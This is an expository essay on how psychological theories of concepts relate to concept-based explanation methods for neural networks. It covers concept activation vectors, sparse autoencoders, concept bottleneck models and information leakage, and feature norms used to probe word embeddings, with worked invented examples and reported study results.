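# Psychological theories of concepts and the explanation of neural networks

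## What psychologists and interpretability researchers each call a concept

In psychology, a concept is a mental representation that a person uses to sort things and to reason about them. Someone who has the concept of a spoon can pick the spoons out of a drawer and expect an unfamiliar one to hold soup. In explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems intelligible to people, a concept is whatever a researcher uses to represent a human-meaningful property, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak", when explaining what a neural network does. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) surveyed work published from 2017 to July 2023 and found the term defined "in very different ways": as a human-made symbol, a cluster of similar samples, a training example or part of one, and a phrase from a textual description.

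Psychologists and philosophers have a far older disagreement about what concepts consist of, and some of their theories look much like the formats interpretability researchers use. How similar they are depends on the details, starting with what a theory of concepts is for.

### What a theory of concepts has to explain

People use concepts to sort things, as when they decide whether an animal is a bird. They also judge some examples to be better than others, so they agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, a quality psychologists call typicality. Once they have sorted a thing, they infer what they have not yet seen, such as that a bird can probably fly. They also learn new concepts and combine old ones into new phrases. The handbook chapter *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a flashlight for catching trout, which a listener has to distinguish from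 a flashlight with a picture of a trout on it. The chapter also warns that studying one function of concepts in isolation can mislead researchers about their structure. The warning also applies to neural networks, since a vector that sorts pictures of spoons correctly may not help with any of the other functions.

Psychology has four main theories of concepts. In the classical theory, a concept is a definition, a set of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) recalls a London judge telling his jury that receiving stolen goods requires that a person possesses the property, that it had already been stolen, and that the person knows this. In the prototype theory, a concept is a summary of the category, such as the average of its members, and things belong if they are similar enough to it. In the exemplar theory, people store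 individual members and compare new things with those. In the theory-theory, a concept's identity depends on its place in a body of causal and explanatory knowledge. For example, the concept of a cat depends on its role in a mental theory of zoology (*Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended*, 2019). Many psychologists now think that people use several of these structures, and the philosopher Edouard Machery has concluded that the term "concept" groups together quite different mental kinds.

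### Concept, category and conception

Part of the trouble is that "concept" is used for a representation, the things it applies to, and what a person believes about them. For snakes, the category is the set of snakes in the world. The concept is the representation in a person's head that refers to them. The conception is the information that person has about them, such as that they lack legs, that some bite, and perhaps a memory of one particular adder.

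Hampton discusses a person who mistakenly believes that snakes are slimy. Externalists about meaning, among them Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that a relation between the thinker and the world settles what a concept refers to. On their view, this person has the right concept, because it refers to the right animals, but a mistaken conception of them. Others would say that the person has the wrong concept of a snake. Hampton proposes easing the dispute by looking at what each concept is judged against. Some concepts are judged against the physical world, others against social convention (legal tender, for example), and the rest against personal experience.

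Psychologists want to know what information people use when they sort things and draw inferences, while philosophers want to know what a concept refers to and what makes it refer to that. A definition would have answered both questions, since people could consult it while sorting and the concept would refer to whatever satisfied it. But experiments showed that people use different information on different occasions, so the two questions need separate answers. The prototype, exemplar and theory-based accounts are therefore best read as accounts of conceptions, meaning the information people use.

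The same gap exists in neural networks. A researcher may find a vector that separates pictures with stripes from pictures without them. This tells us about the information the network carries, but even a high sorting score doesn't establish whether the vector stands for stripes, zebras or some texture that zebras share with deckchairs.

### Activation space and the four formats

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for any given input. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form the activation vector for that input. A layer *l* with *m* units thus maps every input *x* to a point *f*ₗ(*x*) in an *m*-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. These spaces are large. In an image network, a layer is often a stack of grids, which researchers flatten into one list, so a layer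 with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has an activation space of 100,352 dimensions.

Researchers who explain networks by concepts work with four formats. The simplest is the example set, which consists of inputs chosen to show the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, suggest defining "curly" by a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures, and some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. Another format is the attribute, a named property that an input has, lacks, or has to some degree. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of attributes and then predict the output from those predictions alone. Their network for distinguishing 200 bird species relies on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

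The remaining formats represent concepts in activation space. A concept direction is a vector along which the concept is supposed to increase. Kim and colleagues obtain theirs, the concept activation vector or CAV, by training a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of the concept's examples from those of random pictures. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, or hyperplane. A concept region is a bounded or curved part of the space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use regions in *Concept Activation Regions* because the examples of a single concept can fall into several clusters, with striped tigers in one and striped zebras in another, and a single direction may not fit them all.

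With sparse autoencoders, nobody names a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction is *zD*, where the rows of *D* are the features and most of the weights in *z* are zero. People label these features afterwards. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining transformers (the type of network behind current language models), treats labelling as a separate step and defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". Concepts in this sense belong to the network, unlike example sets or attributes, which a person chooses.

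Treating these features as directions is an assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes concepts as directions, where the reconstructions fill a cone extending from the origin, from concepts as points, where the reconstructions stay inside a bounded shape with those points as its corners. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), every sparse autoencoder design assumes some such organisation of concepts, and this assumption determines which concepts the autoencoder can extract and which it may miss entirely.

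### Eight utensils

Nobody can draw a space of 100,000 dimensions, so this example uses an invented plane with two axes, size and woodenness. The plane's layout is based on a real finding about spoons.

In *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, Medin and Shoben (1988) tested Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson's model of how people understand phrases such as "red apple". In this model, an adjective changes only its own dimension, so "red" sets the apple's colour to red and gives colour more weight, but leaves shape and texture unchanged. The model makes the awkward prediction that if a metal spoon is a more typical spoon than a wooden one, it must also be a more typical *large* spoon, because "large" does not affect material.

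Twenty-five students rated how typical various combinations were for twenty nouns. The ratings for spoons below are averaged over both ways of asking (how typical a wooden spoon is as a large spoon, and how typical a large spoon is as a wooden spoon).

| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

People rate metal spoons as better examples of small spoons, and wooden spoons as better examples of large ones. For 19 of the 20 nouns, at least some of the ratings contradicted the model's prediction. Medin and Shoben also derived six ordering constraints from the model, and the data violated them 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their explanation is that size and material are correlated, because people stir pots with wooden spoons but use metal ones for both eating and stirring. They had picked nouns whose dimensions they expected to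 be correlated, so 19 out of 20 is not an estimate of how common such correlations are. They think the correlations are widespread, but their argument for this rests mostly on intuition.

A second experiment, with 46 students, hints at where the correlations come from. Asked which two of white, gray and black were most alike, 73% chose white and gray when the colours described hair, but 57% chose gray and black when they described clouds. Medin and Shoben suggest that this is because gray and black clouds are both associated with storms. If so, people use causal knowledge even when judging how alike colours are.

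The invented data consist of eight utensils, each with a size and a woodenness score. The spoons are at (1,1) and (2,2), both small and metal, and at (5,5) and (6,6), both large and wooden. The non-spoons are at (1,6) and (2,5), both small and wooden, and at (5,2) and (6,1), both large and metal. This exaggerates the real pattern, because a small wooden spoon is still a spoon, though an atypical one. The invented data turn that difference in typicality into a difference in membership, but they preserve the dependence between the two properties. Every size and every woodenness score occurs equally often among spoons and non-spoons, so neither property alone helps to tell them apart. Both groups even have the same average, (3.5, 3.5).

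### Sorting the theories by their mathematics

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) is an earlier attempt to match theories of concepts with machine learning by comparing the mathematics behind each.

| Approach | Mathematics | Psychological counterpart | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractionism | Lattices | Classical theory | Knowledge bases of expert systems |
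| Similarity | Metric spaces | Prototype and exemplar theories | Word vectors |
| Functional | Manifolds | Some aspects of the theory-theory | Variational autoencoders |
| Invariance | Groups | Work on how perception copes with change | Convolutional networks, disentangled representations |

Abstractionism treats concepts as nodes in a hierarchy. Its most precise form, formal concept analysis, defines a concept as a set of objects paired with a set of properties, where the properties are exactly those that all the objects share and the objects are exactly those that have all the properties. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), an interpretability paper, builds its definition of a concept on the same pairing. If the available properties for the utensils are "small", "large", "wooden" and "metal", the four spoons have none in common. An empty set of properties excludes no utensil,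 so the narrowest concept that covers the spoons covers all eight utensils.

On the similarity approach, a concept is a cluster of points that lie close together under some distance measure, and the spoons form two such clusters.

The functional approach goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who objected that a concept is more than a sum of its features, because the features constrain each other. A function can express this constraint. Among the utensils, size minus woodenness equals zero for every spoon and for nothing else, so "spoon" corresponds to the diagonal line through the plane. This line is a very simple example of a manifold, which is a smooth and possibly curved surface of any dimension.

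Invariance concerns what can change while the concept still applies. A representation φ is invariant under a transformation *g* if φ(*g*(*x*)) = φ(*x*) for every *x*. For example, adding the same amount to a spoon's size and its woodenness moves it along the diagonal of the plane defined by those two features, but it is still a spoon.

Otsuka calls the classification partial and makes no claim about how human minds work or whether networks resemble them. Its main drawback for comparing explanation methods is that it is coarse. Prototype and exemplar theories share a row because both measure distance, but they give different results for the utensils. The average spoon is the same as the average non-spoon, so a prototype can't distinguish spoons from non-spoons. A person who remembers the individual utensils can classify a new one at (5.5, 5.5) as a spoon, because its two nearest neighbours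 are remembered spoons. The classification also matches each approach as a whole to a single theory, although one explanation method can borrow from more than one.

### Specification, stand-in and membership rule

It helps to divide a method into three parts before matching it with anything. The specification is how the analyst points to the concept, the stand-in is the object in the model that stands for it, and the membership rule determines which inputs count as instances. This division is made for the present comparison and is not standard in either field. The nearest precedent is *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), which splits a concept representation into a part that humans can interpret, usually examples, and an associated representation in the network's activation space. The membership rule is listed separately because one stand-in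 can be used with several rules.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, shows why it is useful to separate how a concept is specified, what represents it, and what decides membership. Researchers specify the concept with a set of examples, the kind of material exemplar theory starts from, and not with a definition or a list of typical properties. Once the classifier has been trained, the pictures are no longer used, and a single vector represents the concept. That vector is a summary, which is closer to prototype theory. The classifier decides membership by which side of a hyperplane an input falls on. The classical theory would also lead us to expect yes-or-no membership, although in TCAV no single activation is a necessary condition.

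Kim and colleagues also use a graded rule, ranking pictures by the angle between their activation vectors and the CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes against a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that a chief executive may wear. The CAV was specified by pictures of executives, and it had come to reflect their clothes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar specify a concept as TCAV does, with positive and negative examples, but change what stands in for it in the network. They start by scoring each point in activation space by its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. Because the score is computed from the examples themselves, this stand-in is much closer to exemplar theory than a CAV is, even though the analyst does nothing differently. Koh and colleagues specify concepts by name, use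 one unit to represent each attribute, and read that unit's output as the probability that the attribute is present.

A sparse autoencoder feature has no specification of its concept until someone labels it, and researchers can choose the rule for which inputs count as instances. One obvious rule is to count an input whenever the feature is active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests a stricter rule on synthetic two-dimensional clusters. The experimenters rank the autoencoder's units by how well each one alone picks out a known concept, select the best few, and count an input as an instance only if all of them are active. The activity of each selected unit is then necessary for membership, and the activity of all of them together is sufficient, as in a classical definition.

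## Concepts as definitions, and models built on attributes

According to the classical theory, every concept is a rule of this kind. The standard example is "bachelor", which applies to someone if and only if they are adult, male and unmarried, so no bachelor is more of a bachelor than another.

Formal concept analysis, the mathematics that Otsuka pairs with this theory, starts from a table of objects and properties.

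| | Has wings | Has feathers | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no |
| Bat | yes | no | yes |

Each concept pairs a set of animals with all the properties they share, and no animal outside the set has all of those properties. Robins and penguins share wings and feathers, and no other animal in the table has both, so {robin, penguin} with {wings, feathers} is a concept. Penguins and bats share only wings, which robins also have, so the narrowest concept that includes penguins and bats covers all three animals. The concepts form a hierarchy, because a concept with more members always has fewer shared properties.

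Lotze complained that abstraction of this sort is too permissive. Somebody could group cherries with raw meat, ignoring their differences, under a concept of red, juicy food. Otsuka replies that formal concept analysis avoids this problem, since it rejects any set of objects that leaves out another object with the properties its members share. This seems only partly right, because a table with columns for "red", "juicy" and "edible" would still contain Lotze's concept, with strawberries as further members. Whoever chooses the columns decides which concepts can exist, and choosing them is hard. The builders of early expert systems had to extract the relevant properties from human experts, which was such an obstacle that it became known as Feigenbaum's bottleneck.

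### Objections to definitions, and the even numbers

Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Football, Go and Tetris don't seem to share any property that would define them as games. He thought games were linked by family resemblance, where each game resembles some of the others, although two picked at random may have little in common. Biological species are also hard to define, because their members vary so much. Failing to find a definition for one word proves little, since people often use a word well without being able to define it, but failing for many words is stronger evidence against definitions. The concepts that clearly do have definitions are mostly formal ones that somebody introduced with an explicit definition.

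Psychologists added an objection based on typicality. People classify a trout as a fish faster and more reliably than they do an eel. The classical theory doesn't explain this difference, because under that theory both animals simply meet the same conditions.

Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman tested this argument in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They ran typicality experiments on concepts whose definitions nobody disputes, such as "even number". People rated 4 as a better even number than 106 and were quicker to confirm that better examples belonged to the concept. They gave graded ratings even though, when asked directly, they denied that being even comes in degrees.

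So typicality ratings alone can't show whether a concept such as "bird" or "game" has a definition. One way to reconcile the evidence is to say that a concept has a defining core plus a looser set of cues that people use to identify instances quickly. The drawback is that the cues then explain nearly everything psychologists measure, leaving the core to explain very little.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

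Concept bottleneck models put something like a list of conditions inside a network. An encoder *g* turns an input *x* into a score for each of *k* attributes, and an output layer *f* turns the scores into a label, so the whole network is *f*(*g*(*x*)). In the simplest version, *f* is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the attribute scores for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

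Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training these networks:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the attributes that people have marked on each image, and *f* learns to predict the label from those human annotations.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns in the same way, but *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** *g* and *f* learn together, minimising the label error plus λ times the attribute error. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the annotations whenever this improves the label.

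They tested the networks on 11,788 photographs of birds and 36,369 knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the attributes were radiologists' ratings of ten features, such as bone spurs; the label was a severity grade from 0 to 3; and *f* had three layers instead of one.

| Network | Species error | Bird attribute error | Knee grade error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
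| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no attribute layer, so the researchers measured its attribute error by training linear classifiers on its activations afterwards. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays. On the birds it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss.

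Since the label depends only on the scores, a person can correct a wrong attribute and recompute the label. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true values. Correcting two of the ten attributes cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent network did best, as one would expect, since its output layer was trained on true values. But one joint network with a very small λ got slightly worse when given true values.

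*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested networks with six attributes each on a total of 705 real people, a harder test than simulated users. In one study, people had to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. They were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the network's label, and 83% when they also saw its attributes, whether or not they could edit them. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. Seeing the attributes did help on emails that the network had misclassified, where people who saw them but could not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. From both studies, the researchers conclude that these networks help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the attributes, and use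 the controls.

### How a majority vote makes definitions

The bird dataset had 312 attributes, and a single crowdworker had marked each one on each photograph. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in these annotations by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they recorded every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species.

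After this step, any two crows in the training data have identical attributes. The labels form a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, the kind of table that formal concept analysis starts from. Each row works as a definition if no two species have the same row. Apparently none do, since a linear layer trained on the true attributes identified the species with 100% accuracy in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025).

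The vote is closer to prototype theory than to the classical theory, because it summarises a species by its most common properties. The network then trains as if every member had those properties. The labels therefore omit differences within a species, such as those between males and females or between young birds and adults, and they don't record how typical each bird is. The classical theory fits this dataset well because of how the researchers prepared it, so the fit is not evidence that bird species have definitions.

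The knee X-rays come closer to having a real definition, since radiologists use the rated features to assign the grade. But radiologists had rated most of the features only in patients who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed earlier practice and entered zeros for everyone else. As a result, the attributes could not separate the two lowest grades, and the researchers had to merge those grades.

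### Definition or family resemblance?

Suppose a class has three attributes, each scored 0 or 1 with a weight of 1, and an input belongs to the class if its total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, an input needs all three attributes. The rule is then a definition, because each attribute is necessary and together they are sufficient. With a threshold of 1.5, any two attributes are enough. No attribute is necessary, and two members may share only one, which is a small-scale version of Wittgenstein's family resemblance.

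The weights are identical in both cases. Poeta and colleagues distinguish explanations that give each concept's importance for a class from explanations that give a logical rule. Here the importances are the same but the rules differ, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the network has learned a definition. More generally, when no weight is negative, an attribute is necessary only if all the others together can't reach the threshold. With 200 species there is no fixed threshold, because the network picks the species with the highest total. It would still give one of the 200 labels to a bird from a species outside the dataset.

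Graded scores don't settle the question either, because a model that applies a definition can produce them too. Under the threshold of 2.5, a bird that scores 0.99 on each attribute totals 2.97, while one with scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 totals 2.55. Both satisfy the definition, but the first does so by a much wider margin. Similarly, people rate 4 a better even number than 106, although both meet the definition of an even number.

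A linear layer also can't express some simple concepts. Among the eight utensils from the invented example, the spoons are either small and metal or large and wooden. If "small" and "metal" are each coded as 1 or 0, the layer computes *a*·small + *b*·metal + *c*, and the result must be positive for spoons and negative for everything else.

- The small metal spoons require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and the large wooden ones require *c* > 0. Adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0.
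- The small wooden non-spoons require *a* + *c* < 0 and the large metal ones require *b* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0.

No weights can satisfy both. The layer would need a new attribute, such as "size and material match".

### Leakage

The proof assumes that attributes are exactly 0 or 1. Trained networks output scores in between, which can let them do what the proof rules out. Here is an invented set of scores for the utensils.

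| Utensil | "Small" score | "Metal" score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small metal spoon | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Large wooden spoon | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Small wooden non-spoon | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Large metal non-spoon | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", every attribute is correct. A threshold of 0.75 on the total also separates spoons from non-spoons perfectly. If a person then replaces the scores with the true values, the totals become 2, 0, 1 and 1. Only the small metal spoons keep the right label, and accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

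Leakage occurs when an attribute's score carries more information about the label, or about other attributes, than the true attribute does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information *I*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy *H*, the uncertainty there was to begin with. If *c* is the true attribute, *ĉ* the network's score and *y* the label, the concepts-task leakage of that attribute is

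max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Knowing whether a utensil really is small tells us nothing about whether it is a spoon, so *I*(*c*, *y*) is 0. The invented score for "small" is enough to determine with certainty whether it is a spoon, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. A companion measure quantifies leakage for pairs of attributes.

In one experiment on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, two networks predicted both attributes and labels perfectly. Replacing their attribute scores with the true attributes did not reduce one network's accuracy but reduced the other's by 67 percentage points. Attribute accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether a person can safely correct a network. The leakage score is a better but imperfect indicator. Its correlation with this loss of accuracy was 0.72 for networks trained on birds and 0.49 for networks trained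 on skin lesions.

The same experiments tested some causes of leakage. It rose in 7 of 9 kinds of network when the researchers changed the task so that a linear output layer could no longer express it, and in 14 of 15 when they removed attributes that the task needed.

Researchers disagree about whether sequential training prevents leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) argues that it reduces leakage because the encoder never trains on the task labels. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequential networks leaked about as much as joint ones. That is plausible, since an encoder may predict "small" with less confidence for some kinds of utensil than for others, and the output layer can learn from those differences.

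### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the output layer, which removes leakage almost by construction but also lowers accuracy. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) reports 63.6% accuracy on the birds for a network with rounded attributes, against 75.2% for the standard version.

Their own remedy is to make the output side more expressive. Their network pairs up attributes and computes 16 logic gates for each pair, such as AND, OR and exclusive or, in versions that work on scores between 0 and 1. Exclusive or, for instance, becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. On the true attributes of the utensils, this gives 0 for every spoon and 1 for every non-spoon, a distinction the linear layer couldn't draw. The network learns a weight for each gate, and a final linear layer adds up the results for each class. It reached 81.1% on the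 birds, compared with 72.6% for a network with an ordinary multilayer output, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. On synthetic data built from an exclusive-or rule, the network recovered the rule.

Vemuri and colleagues motivate the design with arctic foxes, whose fur is white in some conditions and brown in others. A majority vote would have recorded one colour for every fox. But their final layer is still a weighted sum, so the weights and thresholds, now applied to pairs of attributes, again determine whether a class has a definition or a family resemblance. They also found that random pairings worked as well as learned ones. A different pairing would have produced different rules with similar accuracy, so it is risky to read any particular rule as the network's definition of a class. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) reviews other designs that use decision trees or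 logical rules as the output layer. Some learn the rules from data, and others have people write them in advance.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proposes keeping some leakage. Real attribute lists are usually incomplete, and without leakage a network can't be more accurate than its list allows. He trained networks on the birds with only 22 attributes. A network that predicted species from these attributes alone reached 47.6% accuracy, and one with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Such extra units often make corrections useless, because the output layer learns to ignore the attributes. He prevented this by also training the network to predict the right label when all 22 attributes had their true values. Correcting attributes then improved the network's accuracy, and its five largest weights for each species were on nearly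 the same attributes as in the network without extra units.

His case is strong if the aim is an accurate network that people can correct, but weaker if the aim is to trace every prediction to named attributes, which is what Parisini and colleagues mean by interpretable. They conclude that this kind of network may not suit a task with an incomplete attribute list. Under the classical theory, the 22 attributes in Espinosa Zarlenga's network can form at most part of a definition, because they are not jointly sufficient for anything.

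A model can score low on leakage because its predictions don't depend on its attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with a single training run each. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 on concepts-task leakage, and a design that represents each attribute by a vector instead of a number scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label from the image without going through the attributes.

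### What defines the attributes

The encoder of a bottleneck model learns an attribute such as "black wings" from labelled photographs, without being given a definition. Lee and colleagues contrast this with symbolic AI, where researchers model a concept as a logical predicate and characterise it by its relations to other concepts. In the networks that Bogani and colleagues used, a pretrained encoder turns each image into a vector of activations, and a separate linear classifier for each attribute divides the activation space in two. A concept activation vector comes from the same kind of classifier. So even where the output layer works as a definition, each of its conditions is a direction in activation space that the network learned from examples.

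The majority vote also makes the attribute labels circular. If every crow is labelled "black wings", then in the training data the label means only that a bird belongs to one of the species given that label. A network could predict the attribute correctly by recognising the species, without using the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predictions back to the pixels behind them. As Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the result, high attribute accuracy doesn't show that a network relies only on the features that belong to the attribute.

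An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that the shortcut is only part of the explanation. They pasted each species onto its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. They argue that the bottleneck model did better because several species share each attribute, so the network sees it against several backgrounds. Still, the attribute error was 6.9%, about twice the figure for the original photographs, so the model was probably still using some of the background to predict the attributes.

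John Locke expected chains of definitions to end in simple ideas that come straight from the senses. In the bird dataset, definitions rest instead on crowdworkers' labels, and some crowdworkers marked a species' belly as red while others marked it as rufous.

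## Feature lists collected from people, used to probe networks

For the bird dataset, researchers fixed a list of attributes in advance, and crowdworkers marked which ones each bird had. Psychologists, by contrast, have long collected attributes by giving people a word and asking them to list its properties. They built these datasets, called semantic feature norms, to test theories of memory and meaning. Language model researchers now use these norms to find out what a model's word vectors encode about a word.

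### How researchers make a feature norm

Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, showed each word to 30 people, who had to write at least five properties for it. The researchers then merged different wordings of the same property, partly with software and partly by hand, so that "lives in the sea" and "is marine" became one feature. They merged two wordings only if few people had written both. They also split compound answers, so that anyone who wrote "has a long neck" also counted as having written "has a neck".

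The number of people who gave a feature is its production frequency, which serves as its weight. For "turtle", 23 people wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims and 8 that it is green. The word is represented as a long row of numbers, with a zero for every feature that nobody mentioned for "turtle".

The choice of words also affects the result. The norms that McRae and colleagues published in 2005 included only one flower, the dandelion, so "is a flower" looked unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers to avoid this.

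Researchers who probe networks also use norms by Buchanan and colleagues and by Binder and colleagues. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer set, NOVA.

| Norm | Words | Features | Value for each word and feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (2005) | 541 concrete nouns | 2,526 | How many of 30 people listed it (minimum 5) |
| CSLB (2013) | 638 concrete nouns | about 2,725 | How many of 30 people listed it (minimum 2) |
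| Binder (2016) | 535 nouns, verbs and adjectives | 65 | Average rating from 0 to 6 |
| Buchanan (2019) | 4,436 words, including abstract ones | 3,981 | Share of people who listed it |
| NOVA (2025) | 786 concrete nouns | about 8,200 | True or false |

For their norms, Binder and colleagues chose 65 dimensions, such as "Taste", "Loud" and "Happy", that they believed to have counterparts in the brain, and people rated every word on each dimension instead of listing its features. Every word therefore has a value on every dimension, whereas nearly all the values in the McRae, CSLB and Buchanan norms are zero.

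Even two norms made in much the same way agree only moderately. Devereux and colleagues compared theirs with McRae's on 415 shared words, counting only features that at least five people had listed. They calculated how similar each pair of words was in each norm, and the two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62.

Suresh and colleagues built NOVA to capture what people know but don't write down. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked directly, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. Checking every feature against every word would take about 6.4 million judgements, so the researchers had one language model, Flan-T5, make them and another, GPT-4o, recheck those marked as true. This raised the average number of features per word from about 20 to about 700.

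They then asked people which of two words was more similar to a third, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. NOVA predicted the majority answer 86% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard set of word vectors. But the researchers had picked these questions because NOVA and the original human lists gave opposite answers, so the 86% doesn't generalize to ordinary comparisons. The human data also included few lists per word, since fifty people who each saw up to 75 words can supply fewer than five. The researchers validated the language models only on features that people judged unanimously, which left out about 40% of the pairs people had judged.

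### Mapping word vectors to features

A language model represents a word by a vector, called its embedding. To probe these embeddings, researchers use most of the words in a norm to fit a map from embeddings to feature values. They then use the map to predict the features of the remaining words. If the predictions match the norm well, they conclude that the embeddings encode the features.

Here is an invented example with embeddings of two numbers, *x* and *y*. "Swan" is at (4, 1) and "cello" at (1, 4). Fifteen people listed "has feathers" for the swan and nobody did for the cello, while "made of wood" has the opposite values. The linear map that fits these numbers is

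feathers = 4*x* − *y*, wood = 4*y* − *x*.

"Duck" was not used to fit the map. Its embedding is (4, 2), so the map predicts 14 for feathers and 4 for wood, and the top prediction is correct.

Suppose fifteen people also wrote that a swan is white, and nobody wrote this of a cello. The training values for "is white" are identical to those for "has feathers", so the map is identical, and it predicts 14 for "duck" on whiteness. It would predict the same for any property with those training values, including a made-up one. The prediction depends only on how close the duck's vector is to the swan's. A real norm has hundreds of words, including some for white things without feathers, which helps separate the two features. It is hard to tell from the overall score how well they are separated.

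### Results for static embeddings, BERT and later models

Static embeddings, such as GloVe, give each word a single vector computed from the words that occur near it in text. BERT, a language model from 2018, gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, averaged BERT's vectors for each Binder word over 250 sentences and used the averages to predict the 65 ratings. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in a feature's ratings across words that the predictions explain. The mean R² was 0.646 for the best static embeddings and 0.679 for the best layer of the larger BERT model. It rose to 0.729 when they instead used ten sentences per word, chosen to match the sense the raters seemed to have in mind.

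Some features were much easier to predict than others, and the pattern was similar for every model. "Shape" reached about 0.8 and "Slow" only about 0.3. Later work has tested a wider range of properties. *Where meaning lives* probes models layer by layer for 58 properties of 9,966 words, including how concrete a word is and the age at which people learn it.

BERT has less of an advantage on listing norms, where Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, found that it did about as well as static embeddings. They give 0.36 as the best published score for static embeddings on the McRae norms, on a precision measure that runs from 0 to 1. One reason for such low scores is that a true prediction counts as an error if it isn't on the concept's list, as when a map predicts "has teeth" for "cat" but the cat's list doesn't include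 it.

Researchers can ask recent language models for the ratings directly, without fitting a map. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) gave four open models Binder's 0-to-6 scale and asked them to rate each word on each feature. The individual models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 to 0.74, and the average of the four models' ratings correlated at 0.77. No fitted map could have inflated these correlations, but the Binder ratings have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The models' answers also don't show which vectors inside a model carry the information.

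### Semantic projection

A feature can also be read from embeddings without fitting anything to feature norms. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, drew a line in GloVe's space from "small" to "large" and measured how far along it each animal's vector fell. An animal's size score is the inner product of its vector with the difference between the two adjectives' vectors, **a** · (**large** − **small**). To depend less on the choice of words, they averaged the nine lines that run from "small", "little" or "tiny" to "large", "big" or "huge".

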